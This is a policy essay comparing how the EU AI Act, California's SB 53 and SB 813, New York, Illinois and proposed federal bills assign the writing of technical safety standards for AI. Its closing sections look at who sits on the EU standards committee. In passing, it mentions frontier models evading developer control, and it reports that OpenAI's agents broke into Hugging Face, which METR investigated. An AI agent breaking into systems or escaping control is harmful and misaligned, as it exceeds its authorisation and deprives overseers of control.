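The Commission chose to try out the Code and get feedback on its use before starting work on replacement standards for general-purpose models, according to *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* (Bertuzzi, 2025), an article for the news service MLex. Bertuzzi reports that this approach could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030, and that advances in the technology or changes to the law could make the standards less relevant.

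The date is plausible given the record so far. EN 18286, the quickest of the AI Act standards, took almost three and a half years from request to citation. If the Commission requested a standard for general-purpose models in January 2027 and the work went as fast, citation would come in mid-2030. Evaluating frontier models for dangerous capabilities is also much newer than quality management, the subject of EN 18286, so there is less settled practice for a committee to write down.

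The Commission has a good reason to wait before requesting a standard for these models. A standard written in 2025 would have locked in methods that companies were still changing every few months, and a code is easier to revise. The AI Office plans to review the Code at least every two years. But waiting also prevents the Commission from using common specifications under Article 41 as a fallback, because it can adopt them only after it has requested a standard.

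In the meantime, the AI Office may consider whether a provider has implemented relevant existing technical standards when it assesses the provider's cybersecurity, accountability and governance. Implementing an international information security standard can therefore serve as ordinary evidence in the provider's favour.

### California's duty to describe

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, adaptable model whose training used more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. A developer of such a model is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together have annual revenue above $500 million. Large frontier developers must write, implement, comply with and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological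 weapon or evading its developer's control.

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires the framework to describe how the developer approaches ten matters. The first is "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The others include the thresholds at which the developer considers a model's capabilities dangerous, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of its unreleased models and the risks of using its models internally.

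The law requires the developer to describe an approach, but not to adopt any particular standard or best practice. A developer that explained why it considers the existing standards unsuitable for frontier models would arguably comply with this item. The law does not name a standard or define an industry-consensus best practice, and following a standard creates no presumption that the framework is good enough.

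A standard can still become binding if a developer commits to it in its framework. The developer must comply with its framework, and the state's attorney general can enforce whatever it promises there. Suppose one company writes that an outside auditor certifies its management system every year under ISO/IEC 42001, the international AI management standard. If it lets the certificate lapse, it has broken its framework and therefore the law. If a second company writes that it "considers relevant international standards where appropriate", a violation would be difficult to show. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework. This again puts more risk on the company that was specific, so a cautious lawyer would recommend the vaguer wording.

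SB 53 mentions standards or best practices in two other places. It encourages but does not require developers to make disclosures about new models that are "consistent with, or superior to, industry best practices". It also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of frontier models and their developers, based partly on widely accepted national and international standards. The legislature would have to make any change.

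### When federal rules can replace California's

SB 53 gives outside rules far more weight in incident reporting. Developers must report critical safety incidents, such as a death or injury caused by loss of control over a model, to California's Office of Emergency Services. The Office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute. The substitute must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, and its incident-reporting requirements must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter.

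A developer that wants to use the substitute declares this to the Office. California then treats it as complying to the extent that it meets the requirements in the federal document. If it fails to meet them, it violates California law, even where the document is only guidance. This lasts until the developer revokes its declaration or the Office withdraws the designation, which it must do if the federal document no longer qualifies.

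Within its scope, this clause is stronger than the EU's presumption of conformity because it does not add "unless the contrary is shown". But it covers only the section of the law on incidents, which requires a report within 15 days of discovery and a warning to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The duties to publish a framework, issue a transparency report with each new model and send summaries of risks from internal use to the state are in a different section. A developer that fully followed federal guidance on safety frameworks would therefore still have to publish a framework under California law.

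Only federal documents can qualify, so a text by ISO or an industry association would have no such effect in California unless a federal agency first adopted it in a law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting.

### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, with amendments that brought it close to SB 53, and it takes effect in January 2027. Gluck, in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, finds the two laws' duties on frameworks largely identical, including the item on national and international standards. A framework must describe how the developer "handles" each matter in New York, and how it "approaches" each matter in California. Gluck thinks this may make no practical difference, though "handles" might suggest a greater expectation that the developer has implemented its processes. Neither law prescribes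 specific tests.

California encourages developers to match industry best practices in their disclosures, which Gluck says could create uncertainty because there are no clear benchmarks. New York leaves this out. It also gives its regulators direct power to make rules on how the act works, whereas California reserves changes to its definitions for the legislature. A public authority therefore seems more likely to make the duty on frameworks more precise without a new statute in New York than in California.

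Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If the main criterion is the developer's own framework, an audit can establish that the company ran the evaluations and had the safeguards it promised. To judge whether those evaluations were the right ones, the auditor would need criteria from elsewhere, and no agreed technical standard provides them yet.

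Three major proposals were under discussion in Congress in early December 2026, and none had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the publication Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and the draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. None would override stronger state laws. All three would give a public body a larger role in judging models than the state laws do, and whoever runs the evaluations would have to settle many details that California leaves to each developer.

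### Two frameworks and the standards they name

When California's legislators wrote SB 53, they could already read developers' published safety frameworks. Two from the first half of 2025 give an idea of what "incorporating" standards meant in the industry then.

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy cites several outside documents in its requirements for protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. For models above a certain level of danger, the company commits to using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' techniques, to help identify likely attacks. It also commits to aligning, where appropriate, with existing guidance and standards, such as NIST 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls; SOC 2, a scheme under which accountants examine a service company's controls; and ISO/IEC 42001.

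The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relies mainly on one outside source, a 2024 report on securing model weights by the research organisation RAND. RAND describes five levels of security, from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable states. Google DeepMind recommends a level for each of its capability thresholds, with stricter levels for more dangerous capabilities. It specifies that it is referring to the principles and goals of each level, not the concrete measures RAND lists.

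Anthropic names more documents, including some formal standards that an outside auditor can check, but qualifies the commitment with "where appropriate". Google DeepMind is more precise about when protection must increase because it ties a particular level of protection to a particular danger. However, it takes that level from a research report that never went through a standards body, and it sets aside the part that would be easiest to check. Either passage would probably count as a description of how the developer incorporates standards or best practices.

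The outside references in both documents are about protecting the model from theft. Computer security has had decades to develop its standards. The laws on frontier models exist to address when a model has become too dangerous to release and whether its safeguards against misuse are sufficient. On these questions, both companies relied on their own thresholds and judgements.

### When the yardstick is the industry's own practice

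Where no formal standard exists, the California duty depends mainly on "industry-consensus best practices", which come from the companies under regulation. The legislature acknowledged this in its findings, where it said that the major developers had already made it "an industry best practice" to publish frameworks, but that not all developers reported consistently and sufficiently. SB 53 made publication compulsory and required developers to describe how their frameworks incorporate best practices, which they can look for in other developers' frameworks.

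The European Code has similar origins. Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, compared the safety and security measures in the Code's third draft with what leading AI companies had already committed to or were doing voluntarily. They collected passages relevant to each measure from the companies' public documents. Overlap with existing practice makes a code easier to adopt and is some evidence that its measures are feasible, but it does not show that they are enough.

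Texts derived from industry practice then shape later practice. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, is a sample framework for a hypothetical developer. It draws mainly on the European Code, and also on SB 53 and a collection of elements common to companies' existing safety policies. METR warns that it does not consider the sample state of the art. Still, a new developer that used it as a template would adopt its competitors' practices through all three sources, and its framework would then be further evidence of a consensus.

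Comparing companies only with usual industry practice cannot reveal a weakness they all share. GovAI found that evaluations of biological risk have concentrated on the ordinary public release of a model and have covered trusted access programmes less consistently. Under these programmes, selected customers get a version that may have different safeguards and therefore different risks. A developer that never evaluated its trusted access programme would look normal by industry practice. Only an outside criterion, such as a requirement to evaluate every form in which people can use the model, would show the developer to be deficient.

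European law gives the AI Office more grounds to challenge common industry practice. Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks whatever their competitors do, and the Commission can reject a practice as inadequate even if every company follows it. The Code's requirement for a state-of-the-art framework can also raise standards of conduct, because the AI Office may come to expect one company's better method from the others. People disagree about whether developers' own frameworks are a sensible place to start.

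California's law offers less protection against the weakening of standards. A developer may weaken its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. If one company did so, readers could see from the others' frameworks that it had fallen behind, but if several did, the industry best practices to which the law refers would change too. The framework duty applies only to developers of the very largest models with more than $500 million in revenue, so a few companies could change the consensus.

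## Three views of who should write the detailed requirements

One view is that standards committees should write the detailed requirements, as they do for high-risk AI systems in the EU. A second is that developers should write their own frameworks, as frontier model developers do in California. A third is that public bodies should make the important decisions themselves, because how much risk to accept is a political question even when the answer appears in a technical document. Many people combine these views, and some have changed their minds as models have become more capable.

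### Leaving the detail to standards bodies or licensed verifiers

The main argument for standards bodies is their expertise. A legislature can decide that an AI system for reading medical scans must be accurate, but its members don't know how to measure accuracy across hospitals with different scanners. Many of the people who do know work for companies. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), written to answer questions from a group that monitors corporate lobbying, the European Commission acknowledges that industry supplies most of the experts on the EU's AI standards committee. The Commission calls this "a functional feature" of standards, because standards are highly technical and need industry's input.

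The California Chamber of Commerce made a similar case in 2026 against a proposed seven-member state commission on AI standards. The Chamber argued that no seven people could judge technical standards for AI in health care, finance, transport and the many other fields that use it. Its letter, included in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 813* (2026), said that established standards organisations bring together thousands of specialists in separate committees over many years.

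Supporters also value consensus. The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's in-house science service, describes standards as the product of agreement among many stakeholders. If competing companies, testers and consumer groups have all accepted a standard, it is more likely to be workable, and companies have less reason to resist it.

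A committee can also revise a standard without a change in the law. This is a strong argument for keeping technical detail out of statutes, but it doesn't show who should write that detail instead. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, used the same argument to support the state commission that the Chamber opposed.

Common standards also help companies that sell in many places. Without them, authorities in each of the 27 EU countries could decide for themselves what counts as an "appropriate level" of accuracy. Bisconti and Galisai add that European committees can work in parallel with international ones under the Vienna Agreement, which reduces the differences between European and global practice. American trade associations make the same argument against state rules. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance opposed the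 laws because they would create a separate state regime while national and international standards were still developing. TechNet, another trade association, pointed to similar proposals in Ohio and Connecticut and warned of conflicting sets of "best practices".

Finally, standards give companies legal certainty. Bisconti and Galisai consider this decisive for AI, because the law describes outcomes and processes without specifying how to design a system. A small company may depend on a standard that regulators already accept because, unlike a large one, it may be unable to pay lawyers and engineers to defend its own method.

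All these arguments depend on the committees supplying the missing detail. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, call this "a false hope". Their main example is the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001. It requires a company to set objectives such as fairness, assess its systems' effects against those objectives and document what it does. The company still decides what fairness means, how to measure it and what result is good enough. They compare it with Canada's rules for soft toys. A toy fails if its fabric, held at 45 degrees, catches fire within one second of touching a flame and the flame then travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less.

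The European committees may do better, since the Commission has refused to rely on ISO/IEC 42001 and has asked for criteria that an assessor can verify. But the Joint Research Centre accepts that standards may not be able to set accuracy measures and thresholds for every high-risk system, and expects the standards to govern how providers choose their own. If so, committee experts would set the procedure, but each provider would still decide how accurate its system has to be.

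Hadfield and Clark propose a variant in which private organisations still write the detail, but the state sets the aims and licenses those organisations. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark works at the AI developer Anthropic. They identify two problems with current policy. Governments cannot write technical requirements fast enough, which they call a technical deficit. When governments pass the job to standards bodies, people who are not accountable to the public make choices about values, which is a democratic deficit. Their proposed solution, a regulatory market, works as follows:

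1. The government sets the outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. Private regulators apply for a licence by showing that their methods achieve this outcome.
3. Every company in the sector must hire a licensed regulator, but it can choose which one and switch later.
4. The government audits the results and can suspend or revoke a licence.

A private regulator of self-driving cars might require access to the cars' data and use machine learning to detect risky driving. A competitor might find a cheaper method. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, but any that offered a lower level of safety would lose its licence. Hadfield and Clark hope this competition will attract investment in new ways of overseeing AI, which they think governments are badly placed to invent.

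The model could also work across borders without a global agreement on standards. In one example, seven private regulators check facial recognition systems for unequal treatment of demographic groups. Some examine the training data, others run statistical tests on the results, and one uses panels of people, similar to juries. Each country licenses the regulators whose methods it trusts. A company can enter several markets by satisfying one regulator licensed in all of them.

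*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) develops this idea for the most capable models. Competing private bodies would write the technical standards and model evaluations, and monitor whether developers meet an "elevated standard of care". The proposal relies partly on AI agents, which could let a small team do far more oversight work.

California has now adopted a weak version. Its SB 813 started as a plan for private organisations to certify AI systems, and the law firm Pillsbury noted in April 2025 that certification might give developers a defence in court. By January 2026, a state commission would have chosen the verifiers, which could certify models and withdraw certificates, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). Fathom, the bill's sponsor, compared the plan to financial reporting, where a private board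 writes accounting standards. The opponents included both the Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members sue companies. Legislators then changed the bill twice more:

| Version of SB 813 | Who would write the safety criteria | Effect of a good assessment in court |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Private certifying organisations | Possibly a defence for the developer |
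| January 2026 | Private verifiers, under a state commission | A rebuttable presumption, according to the Senate's cost estimate |
| July 2026 | A state commission | Relevant evidence, but not conclusive |
| September 2026, as enacted | Private verifiers propose their own methods, and a state agency decides who qualifies as a verifier | Relevant evidence, but not conclusive |

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. California's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), also requires the agency to convene standards working groups that include AI safety experts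 and engineers from competing AI companies. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors by 2029 and bars anyone not on it from auditing AI systems for compliance with state law.

SB 813 does not require any developer to hire a verifier, and it sets no safety outcome for verifiers to achieve. It therefore lacks both of the public controls in Hadfield and Clark's model. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of a federal law from June 2026, came closer to that model. It would have a federal centre license verifiers and require large frontier developers to retain one twice a year to check compliance and assess whether their safety frameworks are adequate.

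Hadfield and Clark themselves raise one of the best objections to regulatory markets. They doubt that private regulators would have enough customers to keep competing where only two or three companies develop a type of AI. Frontier AI is close to this situation. A private regulator that loses one large developer might lose much of its income, so it has a reason to be lenient.

Paying for independent verification is already a practical problem. In 2026 METR investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the inquiry used $400,000 in model credits, which OpenAI paid for. This shows how expensive an independent inquiry can be without the developer's help, though it doesn't show that METR softened its findings. SB 813 lets a developer pay its verifier at market rates and forbids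 payments that depend on the result. This prevents the crudest conflict of interest, but the verifier may still want to be hired again.

Outcomes are also harder to measure for catastrophic risks. A government can compare the accident rates of cars under two private regulators. But if the danger is that a model helps someone make a biological weapon, there will probably be no attacks for years under either regulator, even if one is careless. Hadfield and Clark would have an expert group judge whether a verifier's tests justify "high confidence" that the model is safe. This is sensible, but the group would have to evaluate the verifier's methods, so the government would need much of the expertise that the market was supposed to supply.

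### Keeping decisions about acceptable risk public

The firm that sells CV-screening software must address bias, but it could do so in different ways. Suppose 100 younger and 100 older people apply for jobs, and 50 of the younger and 30 of the older applicants are qualified. A tool that makes no mistakes would shortlist 50 younger people and 30 older ones. If the rule required the tool to shortlist the same share of each group, and it chose 40 from each, it would have to reject at least ten qualified younger applicants and accept at least ten unqualified older ones. An engineer can calculate how many mistakes each rule would cause, but engineering expertise isn't enough to choose between them, because the choice depends on what employers owe to groups that may have had fewer opportunities to gain qualifications.

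Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, argued that even ordinary safety standards require someone to decide how much risk is acceptable under uncertainty. The AI Act adds fundamental rights, which makes the choices broader and more contested. Member states must recognise the standards, even though consumer organisations have few resources for taking part in standardisation and the European Parliament has no binding veto.

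Hadfield and Clark agree with this criticism of standards bodies. They contrast AI with the steam boilers that used to explode on American riverboats. In 1836 the private Franklin Institute developed safety standards for boilers, which needed little democratic debate because everyone agreed that boilers should not explode. People agree less about what counts as discrimination. Courts and specialised regulators, which are ultimately accountable to the public, normally decide that using evidence about particular cases.

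Corporate Europe Observatory also objects to the drafting process. In questions to the European Commission, it pointed out that the committee's minutes and list of participants were not public, and that confidentiality rules bound the participants. The Commission replied that members can see these documents and that anyone interested can ask to join through a national standards body. A citizen who wants to know how a committee settled a question about discrimination therefore has to apply to take part in its work.

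The legal scholars Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt share the worry about legitimacy but would still use standards. They propose that standards require testing, documentation and public disclosure, so that people with more legitimacy can make the ethical choices locally. *It's complicated* (2025) cites their work in warning that standards on fairness can create "a false sense of safety". For example, if the Act requires only tests of a system's input data, a committee may not be able to require tests of its decisions. The CV-screening firm could then pass every test of its training data even if its scores disadvantaged older people.

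The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants federal agencies to have the authority to start formal standard-setting for frontier AI and to enforce the resulting standards. The standards could draw on practices developers have already adopted, but a public agency would decide which practices become minimum requirements.

In China, a government-authorised standards organisation has set exact numerical requirements. According to Hadfield and Clark, a Chinese standard for generative AI requires developers to test their models with at least 500 questions that should be refused and 500 that should be answered. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The underlying rules require services to uphold "core socialist values", so the choice of questions is plainly political. The standard shows that such a body can set thresholds quickly,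 but Hadfield and Clark note that its effect on the quality and cost of AI systems is still unknown.

### The Meroni doctrine

EU law may limit how far the Commission can leave these choices to private bodies. The limit comes from the 1958 case *Meroni*. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, had let two private bodies run a scheme to even out scrap metal prices. An Italian steelmaker challenged the payments they demanded, and the Court of Justice ruled in its favour.

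The Court held that the High Authority could delegate clearly defined executive powers if it could supervise their use against objective criteria. The Authority could not delegate wide policymaking discretion, because this would replace its choices with those of a body that did not bear the same responsibility. It also could not exempt the private bodies from conditions that applied to it, such as the duty to give reasons and submit to judicial review.

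Lawyers disagree about whether European standardisation involves delegation. Defenders of the system say it does not, because CEN and CENELEC need no power from the EU to write standards, companies can choose not to follow them, and only the Commission's citation creates a presumption of conformity. Critics reply that companies often have little real choice, since one that departs from the standard may need an outside assessor or a much longer technical file. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe the standards bodies as rule-makers in practice and warn that the AI Act could put "a constitutional bomb" under the EU's system of product law.

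The Court has given both sides arguments. In *James Elliott Construction*, a 2016 case about building materials in Ireland, it ruled that a harmonised standard is part of EU law and that the Court can interpret it. *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) finds this awkward because standards are private, non-binding documents that no parliament debates, yet they have a value similar to law. But the Court also stressed that the Commission initiates, manages and monitors the development of harmonised standards. If that is accurate, public authorities keep the control that *Meroni* requires.

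The Commission's account of its role is less clear. It told Corporate Europe Observatory that it does not interfere in how CEN and CENELEC work and "is not responsible for the content they produce". It can only review a finished standard and decide whether to endorse it. In the same reply, it said it was "strongly involved", much more than usual, and that several officials were following the work on AI. A court would have to decide which description matters more, and whether the power to accept, restrict or reject a text amounts to real supervision of the choices in it.

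The amount of discretion also depends on the standard. A committee deciding when a hiring tool is fair enough has much more freedom than one setting the size of the cylinder for testing toy parts, which is a narrow task with an agreed purpose. In 2014 the Court allowed the EU's financial markets agency to restrict certain trades in emergencies, partly because legislators had defined its powers closely. But that agency is a public body whose decisions the Court can review. The Court has not yet ruled on whether an AI Act standard breaches *Meroni*. EN 18286 mainly deals with how a company organises its work, so a future standard on bias would be a stronger test case.

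### What public bodies can realistically decide

Even if the courts required more public control, authorities would still need people who can do the work. The Chamber of Commerce's point about the seven-member commission also applies to legislatures and many agencies. No parliament can set an acceptable error rate for every use of AI in medicine, education and employment. Hadfield and Clark add that governments struggle to recruit top engineers, who can earn far more in industry.

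A public body that writes the requirements may also lack accountability. The Chamber complained that SB 813 did not make clear whether California's proposed commission would have to follow the state's normal procedure for regulations, including public notice, a comment period and court review. Without these safeguards, a few appointees could have written influential rules with less outside scrutiny than a standards committee's draft receives. The legislature removed the commission from the bill before passing it.

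The best answer to the argument for public control is therefore for legislators to decide the most contested questions themselves and leave measurement methods to specialists. The EU already does this for toys, where the law sets a limit for nitrosamines and a committee designs the test for small parts. For hiring tools, legislators might choose the kind of equality a tool must achieve, and a committee could specify the sample size and statistical test. This would answer much of the democratic objection, but legislators would have to make choices they have so far avoided.

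### Letting developers go first

Some people think it is too early for either committees or agencies to write common standards for frontier AI. Anthropic, for example, said in 2024 that it expected the law to require outside testing of models eventually, but that it was "not obvious what would be appropriate or effective today". It thought the way to find out was to build a trial version and learn from it.

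California followed a similar approach. In September 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and commissioned a report from a group led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, recommended more transparency combined with independent checks. SB 53, a narrower bill that drew on the report's principles, became law that autumn.

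Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, describe SB 53 as a flexible law with requirements "that companies can fill in as they establish best practices". Singer was a lead writer of the expert report. Singer and Phillips-Robins value the law's "evidence-generating" measures, such as published frameworks, incident reports and legal protection for employees who report dangers. Over time, officials could learn from this evidence which methods found problems and which failed, and write better rules.

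A weak standard could be worse than none. If a committee approved a weak test for dangerous capabilities, a company that passed it could claim to have met the accepted standard, and regulators would find it harder to demand more. Developers with different frameworks are in effect trying out different methods. The European Commission is taking a similar approach with its Code of Practice, although the Code is much more demanding than SB 53.

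This argument depends on a useful record and on someone to turn it into standards, and SB 53 is weak on both. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) presents the state's yearly recommendations for updating the law as a way to keep it responsive, but they cover only the law's definitions. SB 813's working groups may partly fill the gap, since they must help identify standards and the agency must report their findings to the legislature.

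The record may also be sparse. Singer and Phillips-Robins note that SB 53 sets a much higher threshold for reporting incidents than earlier drafts did, which could leave governments with less information about future harms. Officials also can't easily learn from companies that measure the same danger differently, a problem GovAI found in evaluations of biological risk. A common reporting format would help, though adopting one would mean setting a standard.

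Americans for Responsible Innovation makes the strongest case against relying on developers' frameworks. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, it argues that a company could write that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant, or could make a serious commitment and later drop it. The state has no systematic way to verify compliance, and SB 53 does not require a company to reduce a catastrophic risk that it finds.

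The group quotes the California expert report to support its position. The report concluded that "transparency alone is insufficient" and called for independent verification, citing the tobacco industry's record of misleading the public. It therefore supports learning from developers' experience, but not leaving developers to report on themselves without checks. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits, but legislators removed that requirement.

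Some developers now want binding rules as well. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the risks were "clearly here". He proposed compulsory testing by qualified third parties for dangers involving cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block a model that failed, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. OpenAI supported SB 813 and AB 1405 and called on Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements, according to Xinhua. These statements weaken the case for waiting because they come from companies that would have to comply, but they do not show that good tests are ready. If Congress adopted Amodei's proposal, somebody would still have to decide what a model must do to pass.

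### Four questions behind the disagreement

People who disagree about who should write the requirements also expect different things to happen in practice. Their main disagreements concern four questions of fact and law:

- **Who drafts and checks the requirements?** Standards bodies are easier to defend if independent experts have real influence and public authorities can recognise a weak text. If a few companies dominate the drafting and officials cannot judge the result, the case for public control is stronger.
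- **Can standards be timely and precise?** A committee that takes years to produce general procedures offers little advantage over developers' own frameworks. If it can write clear tests while they are still useful, there is less reason to wait.
- **Does conformity make systems safer?** Companies can follow a standard that measures the wrong thing. The value of committees, licensed verifiers and agencies all depends on how often this happens and whether anyone notices.
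- **What remains possible when conformity does not bring safety?** A weak standard does more damage if it also protects a company from regulators and lawsuits. If authorities can still intervene and injured people can still win compensation, it matters less who wrote the standard.

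## Who drafts the standards, and whether public bodies can check them

Outsiders cannot look up who employs the experts on JTC 21. CEN and CENELEC keep the committee's membership list on a platform that requires a personal login. According to the European Commission, even that list shows only which national standards body appointed each expert, so a member listed under DIN or AFNOR might work for a software company, a university, a ministry or a charity.

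Before the AI Act, the EU had never used CE marking and harmonised standards to attest to compliance with fundamental rights, according to *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*. A committee that decides how to test a hiring tool for bias needs expertise in both discrimination and software. Its choices can also save or cost AI companies a lot of money. In early 2025, two groups tried to count who was making those choices and reached opposite results.

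### Two counts of the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory had no public list of members, so it identified them itself. In questions that the European Commission answered on 8 January 2025, the group reported finding 143 participants. More than half came from companies or consultancies, 16% (about 23 people) from academia and 9% (about 13) from civil society.

The Commission replied that more than 200 experts were registered, so the count missed at least a quarter of them. Suppose exactly 200 were registered and 72 of the 143 counted, just over half, worked for companies or consultancies. The business share of the whole committee would then be between 36%, if none of the other 57 did, and about 65%, if all of them did. The Commission accepted in the same reply that industry was in the majority, but this does little to confirm the count independently, because the Commission had no official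 figures and the list it could consult does not record employers.

The committee's task group on inclusiveness sent members a questionnaire on 14 March 2025 about their nationality, gender and the interests they represented. According to the European Commission's summary of the results, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" together make up more than half of JTC 21's experts. The summary doesn't include the number of respondents, and the full results are on the same closed platform.

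It is more likely that the two counts treat consultants differently, because the committee can hardly have changed that much in two months. A hypothetical committee of 100 people might have 45 company employees, 15 self-employed consultants and 40 people from universities, public authorities and charities. Corporate Europe Observatory would correctly report that 60% come from business. If the consultants describe themselves as independent in the questionnaire, it would also be correct to report that 55% come from outside industry.

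Classifying a consultant requires knowing who pays her. One who advises hospitals on buying AI has different interests from one who works mainly for a large AI developer. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore wants consultants on the committee to disclose their clients, which they do not have to do now.

The questionnaire's respondents may also be unrepresentative. A trade union official chairs the task group that ran it, and people who care about inclusiveness are probably more willing to fill in a form about it. Corporate Europe Observatory's count could be skewed too, if employees of large companies are easier to identify than other members. Neither count is reliable enough to show which side has a majority. Industry is probably the largest single group in both, since other groups outnumber it in the questionnaire only when four of them are combined.

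### Who holds the pen

A headcount gives the same weight to an expert who drafts a clause and one who attends twice a year, but much of a standard's wording depends on who writes the first version and who stays to argue over the comments. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that in late 2025 the group working on the risk management standard was going through more than 400 requests to reconsider points in the draft. A company that can assign a specialist to such a list full time has an advantage over a charity whose expert has one afternoon a week. Neither the headcount nor the number of requests shows who wrote the draft or who sent the requests.

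The counts also don't measure how experts influence the national bodies, which hold the votes. A company with offices in ten countries can send staff to ten national committees, while a small non-profit usually has people in only one.

Small Business Standards (SBS), which represents small and medium-sized firms, provides the convenor of the working group that drafted EN 18286. The same group is responsible for the standards on risk management and conformity assessment. A convenor runs the meetings and has a say in when the group has reached consensus, so this is some evidence that the biggest technology companies don't run the committee. But small AI companies may want light requirements as much as large ones do, so the arrangement protects better against domination by a few firms than against domination by industry as a whole.

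Corporate Europe Observatory also asked whether it was a conflict of interest for Microsoft to host the committee's plenary meeting in Dublin in February 2024. The European Commission answered that the national standards body in the host country chooses the venue, and that a university hosted the next meeting, in Bath. The venue is weak evidence of influence over the text of the standards.

A shortage of experts probably matters more. ETUC reports that about 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the November 2025 plenary in Copenhagen, where Commission officials attributed the delays largely to a lack of technical expertise. The group working on the standard for datasets was still asking for contributions. When few people can write a standard, those who can have more influence over it, and many of them work for companies that will have to follow it.

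### Seats paid for by the EU

The EU funds four organisations to represent groups that could otherwise not afford to take part in standardisation. All four follow the work of JTC 21. The European Commission gives the following average yearly grants, which cover all their work on standards and not only AI:

| Organisation | Represents | Average EU grant per year | Part in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
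| SBS | Small and medium-sized companies | €1.65 million | Convenes the working group on quality management, risk management and conformity assessment |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Appears to monitor the work without joining technical discussions |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the inclusiveness task group and is active in several working groups |

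The grants total about €4.2 million a year, and the largest goes to a business organisation. The rest, about €2.6 million, funds the representation of consumers, workers and the environment across every field in which Europe writes standards.

The total rose between 2015 and 2023. In its 2025 evaluation of Regulation 1025/2012, the Commission found that EU funding covers most of the four organisations' spending on this work. The organisations still struggled with the length and cost of the process, the governance of the standards bodies, and a shortage of people who know how standardisation works. They also thought that patchy participation at national level weakened them at European level. EU funding can pay for an expert to sit in a working group, but it doesn't give the organisations a vote in national bodies.

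Other non-profits also take part, including 5Rights, which works on children's rights online, and Equinet, a network of national equality bodies. SaferAI, a non-profit concerned with AI risks, attended the Copenhagen meeting through national delegations, another example of how little readers can tell about an expert from the name of a national body. The European Commission has said that civil society experts are "clearly more numerous" on this committee than in work on other safety rules. That is plausible given the list of participants, but the Commission did not give figures for the other committees.

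### What members may not reveal

Two sets of rules restrict what information can leave the committee. Under CEN and CENELEC's internal regulations, working documents should not be shared outside the bodies that cooperate in their work. Under a code of conduct presented at the start of each meeting, participants who use information that is not in the official minutes may not reveal who supplied it or that person's employer without the person's consent.

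Confidentiality rules may make an engineer more willing to admit that a common test works badly, because her remark will not appear in a newspaper next to her employer's name. People can also give up a position more easily when it is not on the public record. But the rules make it very hard to find out where a weak clause came from. Suppose a draft standard on bias first required companies to test a system's decisions, and a later version required them to test only the training data. If a company whose product had failed the first test proposed the change, a member could not tell a journalist.

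The public sees a draft once, during the public enquiry. According to ETUC, anyone in a country that belongs to CEN and CENELEC can comment through the national standards body without being a member of it, although some countries close their consultations early. By then the drafters have made most of the choices. Readers can see the clauses the committee chose, but not the alternatives it rejected or why it rejected them. For AI standards that skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry, the enquiry is also the last chance to object before CEN and CENELEC adopt the text.

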